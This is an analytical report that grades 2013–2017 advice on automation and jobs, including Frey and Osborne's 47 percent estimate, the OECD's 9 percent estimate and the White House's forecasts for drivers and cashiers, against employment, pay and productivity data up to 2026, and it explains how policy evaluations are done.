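# Automation policy advice of 2013 to 2017, graded against later evidence

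## What governments were advised to do, and how the advice is graded

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Worry about its effect on employment is old. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes wrote about the unemployment that would follow if people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. The worry returned to politics after 2013, and for about four years economists, consultancies, technology investors and governments published forecasts of what robots and artificial intelligence (AI) would do to jobs, along with advice on how to prepare.

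Part of the reason was the technology. On a well-known image recognition test, the best AI error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. Another part was the US economy, where the share of output going to profits had grown since about 2000 while the share going to pay had shrunk. Both facts appear in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the White House's main statement on the subject.

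In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Their figure measured what machines could do, not how many jobs would be lost. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, traced much of the public alarm about automation to studies of this type. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey forecast that automation would displace between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030, a range that seems too wide for governments to plan around.

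The advisers were asking governments to prepare for rapid automation that the productivity statistics did not yet show. If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should have been rising quickly, but the White House staff acknowledged that US productivity growth had dropped from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005.

### The main documents

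Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *The Second Machine Age* in 2014. They expected digital technology to bring large overall gains and widen the gaps between people. For the near term, they advised better schooling, help for start-ups, a review of regulation, more visas for skilled immigrants and databases to match job seekers with employers. An interview, *How to stay ahead of robots in the ‘second machine age’* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014), added infrastructure to the list, because no robot could yet climb a bridge to repair it or fix a school boiler.

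In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 6)* (2018), Carlota Perez, who studies the history of technological revolutions, called Brynjolfsson and McAfee's remedies "timid in scope" beside the book's alarming picture of the future. She has a point, but the modesty was deliberate. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that their proposals shared "one simple and modest goal", faster growth, which a country can want whether or not the predicted automation arrives. *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 8)* (2018) discusses their longer-term ideas. They preferred a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings through the tax system, to a basic income, which pays everyone regular cash with no work requirement or income test. They feared that a basic income would discourage work.

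In June 2015 Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2015) issued the *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*. Co-signatories included the economists Laura Tyson and Michael Spence, the investor Vinod Khosla, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind. In the full text, carried by the economics blog Digitopoly (2015), they called "will robots eat our jobs?" the wrong question because it assumes that people have no power over what technology does to work. They asked for policy changes in education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, trade, immigration and research, for companies that spread opportunity more widely, and for more research.

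The letter contains no programme, budget or target, so it is almost impossible to grade. McAfee was a little more specific a month later in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (2015), where he listed education and immigration reform, infrastructure investment and more support for basic research. Brynjolfsson backed a new call for action in July 2026, this time through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026).

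Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur, went much further. His *Rise of the Robots* won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year, according to *Will we see a 'rise of the robots'?* (World Economic Forum, 2015). Ford argued that software can learn any job that is predictable enough, including a lot of office work. In *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?* (Worrall, 2015), he said that people who repeatedly produce the same kinds of reports were among the most exposed. In his view, retraining factory workers for office jobs would therefore no longer protect them. He also argued that since most people get their income through a job, mass job loss would remove the customers businesses depend on.

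Ford proposed a guaranteed income, which he described in the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015) as enough to survive on but not generous. Strictly, a guaranteed income is regular unconditional cash for a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. Ford wanted it to go to everyone, so his proposal is a basic income in the sense above. He admitted that it was "completely unthinkable" in the politics of the day. The economist Robin Hanson was unpersuaded by Ford's premise. In *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, he described Ford as predicting that most adults would be unable to find work because of fairly dumb machines that specialize in particular jobs.

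The White House report came out on December 20, 2016, a month before the Obama administration left office. Its authors set out three strategies:

1. Invest in AI and develop it, with more research funding, a larger and more diverse AI workforce and attention to competition.
2. Educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future, from preschool to college, apprenticeships and job training.
3. Help workers through job changes and strengthen their position, with better unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions, a more progressive tax system and wage insurance (a temporary payment that replaces part of the lost pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one).

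They declined to give a single forecast. Their scenarios ranged from AI having no large new effect, with the trends of recent decades continuing, to a bigger shock that left many more workers in need of help. They cited estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were under threat over a decade or two. For comparison, they noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, and other businesses create slightly more. They also rejected replacing the safety net with a basic income, arguing that policy should not start by "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

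The public summary was less cautious than the report. According to the report, AI-driven change had "the potential to disrupt" the livelihoods of millions of Americans, but according to the White House staff's summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, it "will also disrupt" them. Anyone grading the forecast has to decide which version to grade.

European advisers worked from similar forecasts but put more emphasis on redistribution. In *What are the policy options?*, a review for the European Commission, Cséfalvay (2019) sorted the proposals into robot taxes to fund a basic income, wider ownership of robots, and training in the creative and social skills that machines lack. A European Parliament committee's 2016 draft report urged member states to seriously consider a general basic income. The full Parliament removed that call from the resolution it adopted in February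 2017.

### Advisers who rejected the diagnosis

Many people at the time thought the alarm was wrong. Goolsbee observed in *Public Policy in an AI Economy* that economists have generally been less pessimistic about AI and jobs because, historically, new jobs have appeared as old ones disappeared.

*Robots, Automation, and Jobs*, published in 2017 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the bluntest case that automation does not raise unemployment. It argued that companies automate only when doing so saves money, the savings reach customers through lower prices, and customers spend them on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. It also argued that a basic income would raise unemployment by encouraging people not to work. ITIF further claimed that automation will never outrun the creation of new jobs. Its argument does not support a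 claim that strong, because it explains why spending should reappear but gives little indication of how fast, where, or at what wage new jobs would follow. ITIF partly conceded this by asking the government to do more for workers who have to change jobs or occupations.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that concentrates on low- and middle-income workers, also thought robots were a distraction, but it disagreed about nearly everything else. *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) attributes stagnant pay to political decisions on trade, collective bargaining, labour standards and how much unemployment to tolerate. Unemployment had fallen from 10 percent to under 5 percent since 2010, which is not what one would expect from a surge of automation. Of the two popular remedies, the institute thought education and training too weak and basic income utopian.

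People who agreed about the forecast still disagreed about policy. ITIF and the White House disagreed about the forecast, but both wanted more help with job transitions.

Eight pieces of this advice, two of them forecasts, are specific enough to check.

| Forecast or advice | Who put it forward | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk | Frey and Osborne | Machine learning extends automation beyond routine work |
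| Drivers, cashiers and radiologists will lose work | Executive Office of the President, for drivers and cashiers | Machines will soon do the central task of these jobs |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs | Executive Office of the President | New jobs will exist, but displaced workers lack the skills |
| Teach more people to code | Executive Office of the President | Demand for computing skills will keep growing |
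| Support new businesses | Brynjolfsson and McAfee | Entrepreneurs invent the industries that replace old jobs |
| Pay a basic income | Ford, in Worrall | There will not be enough jobs |
| Tax robots | Proposals that Cséfalvay reviewed | Income will move from workers to the owners of machines |
| Offer wage insurance, better unemployment benefits and wage top-ups | Executive Office of the President | People will find new work, but slowly or at lower pay |

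### Three grades

A recommendation can be right or wrong in several ways, so each one needs more than one grade.

- **Premise:** did the belief about the world on which the recommendation rested turn out true? It held, partly held, failed, or is untested.
- **Adoption:** did governments do what the advisers asked? They adopted the advice, adopted it in altered form, or did not adopt it.
- **Result:** did the policy do what it was meant to do in the places that tried it? It worked, gave mixed results, did not work, or the answer is unknown.

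A forecast is all premise. For the two forecasts, adoption and result concern whatever governments did because they believed them.

In an invented case, an adviser warns a regional government in 2015 that machines will push unemployment to 25 percent by 2025, and recommends free machine-maintenance courses for 10,000 people a year. The government pays for 1,000. In 2025 unemployment is 5 percent. Researchers find that the trainees earn $3,000 a year more than they would have without the course. A place costs $6,000, the same amount White House staff assumed in 2016 for retraining one person. The premise failed and the government adopted the advice in altered form, but the policy worked, because the extra earnings cover the cost in two years.

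The forecast and the policy's results need separate grades, because a single overall grade would mislead. Someone who remembered only the failed forecast would close a useful programme. Someone who saw only the earnings gains might trust the adviser's next forecast, even though those gains did not depend on the last one. Adoption also needs its own grade, because a government's refusal is evidence about budgets and politics and hardly any evidence about whether the policy would have worked.

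The grades are connected in one way, because "worked" always means "worked under the conditions of the test". The course in the example raised earnings in a region with 5 percent unemployment. If a quarter of the workforce had been out of a job, employers might have had no vacancies for another thousand mechanics, and the test doesn't show what the course would have done then. This matters a lot for basic income, which Ford meant for a world without enough jobs.

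The premises behind the advice also need careful grading. The mass unemployment that Ford feared had not arrived by November 2026, when the US rate was 4.0 percent. But the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Employers also cut 6,000 jobs, though economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can understate the harm to workers.

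Many recommendations also had a second premise that did not depend on robots. The White House staff wrote that most of their strategies would matter regardless of AI. They cited research showing that workers who lost jobs when a plant closed or a company moved still earned at least 10 percent less than before, ten or more years later. If that is the premise, the fact that robots have not caused mass job losses does not refute it.

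### How researchers tell whether a policy worked

The result grade depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe it directly. Suppose the trainees in the invented region earned $24,000 before the course and $34,000 two years later. Some of that $10,000 gain may have come without the course, because many of them had just lost a job when they enrolled, and people in that position often find another one without help. If similar people who took no course went from $24,000 to $31,000, the course added $3,000 and ordinary recovery accounted for the other $7,000.

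It is hard to find similar people to compare, because those who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't and might have earned more anyway. In a randomized trial, a computer might pick 500 of 1,000 applicants at random to take the course. Determined people should then end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so a later gap in earnings can be attributed to the course. The groups also need to be large. With only ten people in each, one trainee who happens to land a job paying $30,000 more than the others raises the group's average by $3,000, as much as the whole effect.

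Governments often cannot assign a policy by lottery, because a new law or tax applies to a whole region at once. Researchers then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a region starts a hiring subsidy and its share of adults in work rises from 70 to 73 percent, while the share in a neighbouring region without the subsidy rises from 68 to 69 percent. The subsidy's estimated effect is 3 minus 1, or 2 percentage points. This assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, so the estimate is wrong if, for example, a car factory opened in the first region that year.

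Research on robots uses similar reasoning. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets that had many jobs in robot-using industries with those that had few, from 1990 to 2007. The Economic Policy Institute thought their local estimates were good but objected to the model they used to turn those estimates into a national loss of up to 670,000 jobs, or about 40,000 a year. The objection has merit because a comparison between places shows only how one did relative to another. Anything that helps or hurts all of them, such as cheaper goods, cancels out.

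Finally, attrition, the share of participants who drop out before researchers measure the results, can make a program appear to have an effect when it has none. For example, a useless course might be tested with 100 people in the training group and 100 in the comparison group. In each group, half earn $40,000 and half earn $20,000, so both averages are $30,000. If 25 of the low earners in the training group ignore the follow-up survey out of embarrassment, the average among the 75 who reply is about $33,300, and the course appears to have raised earnings by about $3,300. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by taking earnings from tax or payroll records, although payroll records leave out self-employment and cash work.

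## The forecast that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

The 47 percent figure became the best-known number in the debate. Frey and Osborne (2013) wrote in *The Future of Employment* that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet quantified how recent progress in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) would affect employment. By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 academic citations, according to Coelli and Borland (2019) in *Behind the headline number*. Researchers had by then applied the scores behind the figure to workers in Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and about 40 developing countries. Most people who quoted the figure took it to mean that 47 percent of jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne had calculated something different.

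### How Frey and Osborne got the number

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks people do in each occupation and rates the skills and abilities the work requires. They could use 702 of its occupations, which covered 138 million jobs in 2010, about 97 percent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne judged only 70 of the 702 occupations by hand. With a group of machine learning researchers from an Oxford workshop, they read the job descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. The 37 that got a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, loan officers and accountants.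 Surgeons, clergy, plumbers, preschool teachers and waiters were among the 33 that got a 0.

To extend 70 judgements to the other 632 occupations, they needed something measurable that separated the 1s from the 0s. They argued that machine learning could already automate almost any task for which there was enough data, apart from tasks that ran into one of three "engineering bottlenecks". They picked nine O\*NET ratings to stand for these:

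- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

The ratings describe how much of each ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, a low rating corresponds to screwing in a light bulb and a high one to performing open-heart surgery.

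Nine ratings make each occupation a point in a nine-dimensional space, and 70 of those points are labelled 0 or 1. A Gaussian process classifier estimates the labels of the other points from their neighbours. It gives every point a hidden score and assumes that nearby points have similar scores. In the version Frey and Osborne chose, the correlation between two occupations' scores falls with the distance d between them as e^(−d²/2), with distance in units that the method fits to the data. A labelled occupation at a distance of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.88 and strongly affects the estimate, while one at a distance of 3 has a correlation of 0.01 and has almost no effect.

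The classifier then turns the hidden score into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a score of 4 gives 0.98. An occupation that resembles none of the 70 ends up near 0.5. A Gaussian process is more flexible than a simple regression, which assumes that each rating always pushes the probability in the same direction. It can detect, for example, that one rating matters only when another is high.

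Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. They measured the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen 1 above a randomly chosen 0, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Theirs scored 0.89, against 0.83 for a simple regression. This is a good result, but it shows only that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the ratings. If the researchers at the workshop were consistently too optimistic about machines, the classifier would reproduce their optimism and still score 0.89. They acknowledged that the true answer for any occupation "can be judged only once an occupation is computerised".

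Finally, Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3, then added up the workers in each band. The high-risk band held 47 percent of US employment, the medium band 19 percent and the low band 33 percent. The 47 percent is therefore the share of US workers in 2010 whose occupations resembled, on nine ratings, the jobs a group of machine learning researchers thought machines could do completely.

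### Weak points in the method

The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk for a range of cut-offs. Their figure at 0.7 is 48 percent rather than 47 because they used slightly different employment data.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Share of US jobs above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent |
| 0.7 | 48 percent |
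| 0.8 | 43 percent |
| 0.9 | 31 percent |
| 0.95 | 17 percent |

Coelli and Borland also doubted some of the labels. The O\*NET tasks for accountants and auditors include interviewing workers, advising managers and designing accounting systems, and it is hard to see how anyone in 2013 concluded that machines could do all of that. Part of the problem was that the labels were conditional on enough data being available, when collecting information is much of what many skilled workers do. Part of this criticism has held up less well. Coelli and Borland thought AI was unlikely to replace people in interpreting financial information, but language models now routinely interpret financial documents.

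Their objection about dexterity seems more damaging. If machines struggle to handle objects, jobs that need nimble hands should get lower risk scores, but they get higher ones. Frey and Osborne's average manual dexterity rating is 22 for low-risk occupations and 36 for high-risk ones. The classifier could learn that dexterity limits automation only if the labels reflected it, and among the 70 labelled occupations, the three perception and manipulation ratings have no clear relation to the labels. This suggests that the researchers at the workshop were not thinking much about dexterity when they labelled each occupation 1 or 0.

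Few workers fell in the medium-risk band, which Frey and Osborne took to mean that automation would come in two waves with a "technological plateau" in between. Coelli and Borland thought the gap was much more likely to come from the formula, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 when about half of the labels are 1s.

### The OECD's 9 percent

In 2016 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an estimate a fifth as large. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that machines usually take over tasks and seldom whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different work. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks scored 98 percent for risk in the 2013 study, yet only 24 percent of them did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who scored 92 percent, the share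 was 4 percent.

Arntz and colleagues scored individual workers, using an OECD survey of adult skills that had asked people in many countries what they did at work. They attached the 2013 scores to the American respondents, estimated how the score varied with each person's tasks and characteristics, and used that relationship to give every worker a new score. Only 9 percent of US workers scored 70 percent or above. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with a range from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

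The 47 percent and 9 percent estimates both depend on the same 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues started from the 2013 scores. A mistake at the workshop would therefore carry over into both, and choosing a figure between them would not remove it.

Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), pointing out that the inputs to the 9 percent estimate included sex, education and income as well as tasks. An accountant who got a raise would look safer from automation, though neither the job nor the machines had changed. They also doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to explain such a large gap between the two estimates. They expected companies to simplify work so that machines could do it, much as farms everywhere ended up using tractors.

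Coelli and Borland's explanation is that the survey data divided workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. I find this more convincing than either side's.

The blending matters because a group can include very different jobs. If half of a group's workers have a job that scores 0.95 and half have one that scores 0.35, the blended score is 0.65, and nobody in the group clears the cut-off, although half did before the blending. The argument about tasks is sound, but 9 percent is probably too low an estimate.

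### A forecast with a date

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) did attach a year to its forecast. In the first half of 2015, the Forum asked personnel chiefs and other executives at 371 companies how they expected employment in their industry to change by 2020. It multiplied the expected changes by the number of people in each type of work across 15 economies and estimated that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2 million gained. It expected about two thirds of the losses to be in office and administrative work.

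The Forum's forecast of a net loss of 5.1 million jobs made alarming headlines, but it amounted to a fall of about half of 1 percent over five years, because the types of work it covered employed almost 1.1 billion people. That figure excludes China's 770 million workers, for whom the Forum had no comparable data. The forecast was not mainly about AI, which only 7 percent of respondents named as a top trend for their industry. The executives were mildly optimistic about the United States, where they expected 1.37 new jobs for each one lost, according to the news site IT-Online.

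Nobody can fairly test the total the executives predicted, because the pandemic destroyed far more jobs in 2020 than they had expected. They seem to have been right that office work was weak, at least in the United States, where employment in routine office and sales jobs had already almost stopped growing.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

That last finding comes from Coelli and Borland, who compared the 2013 risk scores with employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. They tested whether occupations with higher scores had done worse than the others, not whether 47 percent of jobs had vanished, because Frey and Osborne had not estimated how many jobs would actually be lost.

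High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent in those five years and the rest by 10.9 percent. That gap could easily be chance, since one at least as large would appear about 15 percent of the time if the label were unrelated to growth. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be chance.

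But economists already had a way to predict this. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had sorted jobs by whether their tasks are routine, meaning they follow explicit rules, and whether the work is mental or manual. Once Coelli and Borland took those categories into account, the 6.6 points shrank to 2.7, which is indistinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, and the other categories by 11 to 12 percent. The 2013 scores correctly marked routine office work as vulnerable (81 percent of it fell in the high-risk band), but they added nothing detectable to the older method. Frey and Osborne had called the existing frameworks inadequate for technology that goes beyond routine tasks, so this is a fairly direct test of their main contribution, and the scores failed it.

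Employment also grew more slowly in the third of jobs that needed the least perception and manipulation than in the middle third. This fits Frey and Osborne's argument that jobs requiring dexterity are harder to automate, an effect their scores had missed. Some scores for individual occupations were far off. Personal care aides had a high-risk score, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

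Other comparisons had similar results. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries over roughly the 2010s. Employment grew in all of them, and overall it rose 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs. *Oops*, an article published by the think tank ITIF nine years after the forecast, reported a correlation of only 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in losses. Between 2013 and the end of 2021, employment grew 16.4 percent among insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, and fell 8.9 percent among recreational therapists, who had the lowest.

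The most recent test, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, covers 2019 to 2024. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, began with the 40 occupations where AI seemed most applicable and the 40 where it seemed least applicable, based on an earlier study of people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They could match 70 of the 80 to the 2013 scores.

| 2013 risk band | Occupations matched | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Average change in pay, 2019–24 |
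|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3 percent | +26 percent |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6 percent | +21 percent |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8 percent | +22 percent |

The moderate-risk band did worse than the high-risk band only because of one occupation. The averages count every occupation equally, however few people work in it, and the high-risk band includes models, whose employment rose by 131 percent. That band's 36 published changes, rounded to whole percentages, add up to minus 89, an average of about minus 2.5 percent. Without models, the other 35 add up to minus 220, an average of about minus 6 percent, which is about the same as the moderate band. An outlier also raises the low-risk average, which drops from 8 to about 5 percent without prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55 percent.

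The simple average across all 70 occupations is a fall in employment of about 1 percent. Weighted by number of workers, the result is a rise of about 283,000, or 2.3 percent, based on other totals that Broady and colleagues give for almost the same set of occupations. The set covers only about 12 million workers, less than a tenth of US employment, and it is not a random sample because it comes from the two extremes of a different measure. The pandemic also fell between the two years compared, 2019 and 2024. Telemarketers (down 51 percent) and switchboard operators (down 47 percent) fit the 2013 forecast very well, but I would not put much weight on the averages.

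### Was it a forecast at all?

Osborne and Frey have responded to such criticism by saying that the study made no forecast to test. In their 2018 article, they wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction" and that it "said nothing about the pace at which jobs will be automated away". The study estimated what machines could do, and employers' decisions also depend on many other things.

Frey and Osborne are right that they did not forecast how many jobs would be automated. "The Future of Employment" (2013) states that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and it lists wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance among the factors left out. ITIF was therefore unfair to describe the study as an estimate that 47 percent of jobs would probably be eliminated.

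Frey and Osborne's 2013 wording counts against them on the pace of automation. They described high-risk jobs as automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and in their conclusion as jobs they expected could be automated "relatively soon". They suggested reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline". They also wrote that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated" and that forklifts were "imminently automatable". By 2024, the occupation that includes forklift drivers had grown by 28 percent since 2019, according to Broady and colleagues' figures. Frey and Osborne did hedge with "perhaps" and "rough", but a government official who read the study and planned for automation between 2023 and 2033 would not have misread it.

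Their 2018 article also compares the 47 percent with farming, which employed over 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. The comparison makes the number look ordinary, but farming's decline took most of a century. Governments were worried about the speed of job losses, and an economy can absorb losses on that scale much more easily over a century than over 20 years.

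### The US labour market since 2013

National statistics show no sign of automation at anything like the pace the public inferred from the study. Unemployment averaged 7.4 percent in 2013 and about 3.7 percent in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It jumped during the lockdowns of 2020, fell back within two years, and was 4.0 percent in November 2026. ITIF counted 16 million more US jobs in 2022 than in 2013.

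The share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job is a better guide, since it also reflects people who have stopped looking for work. Most people of that age have finished studying but not yet retired. The share rose from about 76 percent in 2013 to about 80 percent in 2019 and nearly 81 percent in 2024. Late 2026 looks weaker, with a shrinking labour force and a month of job cuts, but any effect AI may have had would come from the technology of 2025 and 2026.

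Pay rose faster than prices in several low-wage jobs. Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage workers in the near future, which should have held down their pay. In the data that Broady and colleagues collected, average pay rose between 2019 and 2024 by 36 percent for dishwashers, 35 percent for maids and housekeeping cleaners, and 33 percent for restaurant hosts, while consumer prices rose by about 23 percent. Pay rose by only 19 percent for editors and 16 percent for writers, although Frey and Osborne had rated both as very safe in 2013. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have had to pay more to fill physically demanding jobs that were still necessary.

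Productivity is the most direct check on the forecast. If machines took over the work of 47 percent of employees and total output stayed the same, output per hour would be 1/0.53, or 1.89, times as high. That is growth of 3.2 percent a year over 20 years, or 6.6 percent a year over ten, before counting any other source of growth. In 2022, ITIF called productivity growth since 2013 "anemic at best." It has improved since, and output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That is still slower than in the decade after 1995.

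National employment totals rule out a loss of work on the scale that the 47 percent figure suggested. They don't prove that machines destroyed no jobs. Employment might have grown faster without the machines, and the totals don't show how many people lost good jobs and found worse ones.

### The bottlenecks and the grade

Employment held up, but the technology moved past the limits the scores depended on. Frey and Osborne thought the three bottlenecks would protect the jobs that relied on them for another decade or two. Broady and colleagues reexamined each bottleneck, and some of the 2013 examples now look dated.

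In 2013 robots had trouble recovering from mistakes such as dropping an object. Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, can now do so using a single AI model that controls both walking and grasping, without separate training for each task. Frey and Osborne used a subtle joke as their example of something a computer would struggle to produce. In a 2024 experiment, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, as funny as or funnier than jokes by humans. Chat programs in 2013 also lacked the social intelligence to convince judges that they were human. In a 2025 University of Geneva study, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people. Doing well on a test is very different from comforting a frightened patient, and robots still lag further behind people than language models do, but all three barriers are lower than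 Frey and Osborne expected.

Language models have changed which jobs look exposed. Writers, editors and mathematicians all had 2013 scores below 0.07 because their work takes originality, but all three are now on the list of occupations where Copilot is most applicable. By 2024, employment had changed little for writers (up 4 percent) and editors (down 1 percent), but had fallen 16 percent for mathematicians, a small occupation. Frey and Osborne expected automation to reach creative and social work last, after transport, offices and factories and then a long plateau, but language models reached much of that work first.

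Frey and Osborne's premise that machine learning would extend automation beyond routine work was correct, to a greater extent than they anticipated. Their estimate of which jobs were exposed did no better than a 2003 classification, and their rough timeline of "a decade or two" was too fast for the decade that ended in 2023. AI may yet make a large share of US jobs replaceable by 2033, the longer end of that range, though many of those jobs would be ones scored as safe in 2013. The premise grade is **partly held**.

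## Forecasts about drivers, cashiers and radiologists

The 47 percent estimate covered hundreds of occupations, so the outcome for any one job could not confirm or refute it. Other forecasts from those years were about specific jobs. In 2016 the White House singled out drivers and cashiers, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. For each forecast, whether a machine can now do the main task is a separate question from whether fewer people have the job.

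### Drivers

The Executive Office of the President estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing US jobs. Its economists listed six kinds of driver, judged what share of each the technology might replace, and multiplied that share by the number of those jobs in May 2015.

| Drivers | Jobs, May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
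| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 80–100 percent | 1.34–1.68 million |
| Light trucks and deliveries | 826,510 | 20–60 percent | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client buses | 505,560 | 30–40 percent | 152,000–202,000 |
| Ride-hailing (self-employed) | 364,000 | 90–100 percent | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxis and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100 percent | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity buses | 168,620 | 60–100 percent | 101,000–169,000 |

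School bus drivers got a low share because they also look after children. Heavy truck drivers make up more than half of the total at both ends of the range, so the forecast depends mostly on them.

Beside the estimate, the White House staff warned that the changes "may take years or decades". But later in the same document, they wrote that drivers and cashiers were likely to face displacement or restructuring, and that without new policies millions of Americans would "experience economic hardship in the short-run".

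The short-run forecast was wrong about drivers. By May 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.07 million heavy truck drivers, 23 percent more than in 2015. The number of light truck and delivery drivers rose from 827,000 to about a million over the same period. Ride-hailing drivers are harder to count because they are self-employed and many work only a few hours a week. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats*, a chapter of the president's 2019 economic report, cites a JPMorgan Chase study in which 2.4 percent of people had earned money from a ride-hailing platform in the year to March 2018. Taxi drivers lost a lot of business in those years, but they lost it to ride-hailing drivers.

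Driverless vehicles did arrive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has sold rides without a driver in the Phoenix area since 2020. By January 2026 it had expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and Baidu ran a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025, a tiny number compared with the US ride-hailing workforce. Its main American rival, Cruise, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. In trucking, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

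The long-run forecast is still unresolved. Governments would have risked little by acting on it, since the White House proposed job search assistance, training and wage insurance for drivers once they lost their jobs. A driver who treated the forecast as career advice would have risked more, because truck and delivery drivers earned more than other people with the same schooling. A trucker who quit in 2017 would have given up that premium years before automation put it at risk.

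### Cashiers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3.5 million cashiers in 2016 and about 3.2 million in 2024, a drop of roughly a tenth while total employment grew by about a tenth. The White House correctly forecast a decline in cashier jobs but gave no figure for it.

AI had little to do with the decline in cashier jobs. A self-checkout till needs a barcode scanner and a scale, both much older than the AI boom, and the customer does the cashier's work. Online shopping needs no till, and its share of US retail sales rose from about 8 percent in 2016 to about 16 percent in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites both self-checkout and online shopping as reasons to expect cashier jobs to keep falling. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the pandemic moved shoppers online while also closing shops.

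The technology closest to an AI cashier has been less successful than the barcode scanner. In 2024 Amazon removed the cameras and sensors that let customers leave its US Fresh grocery stores without stopping at a till. Dollar General removed ordinary self-checkout from thousands of stores the same year, partly to reduce theft.

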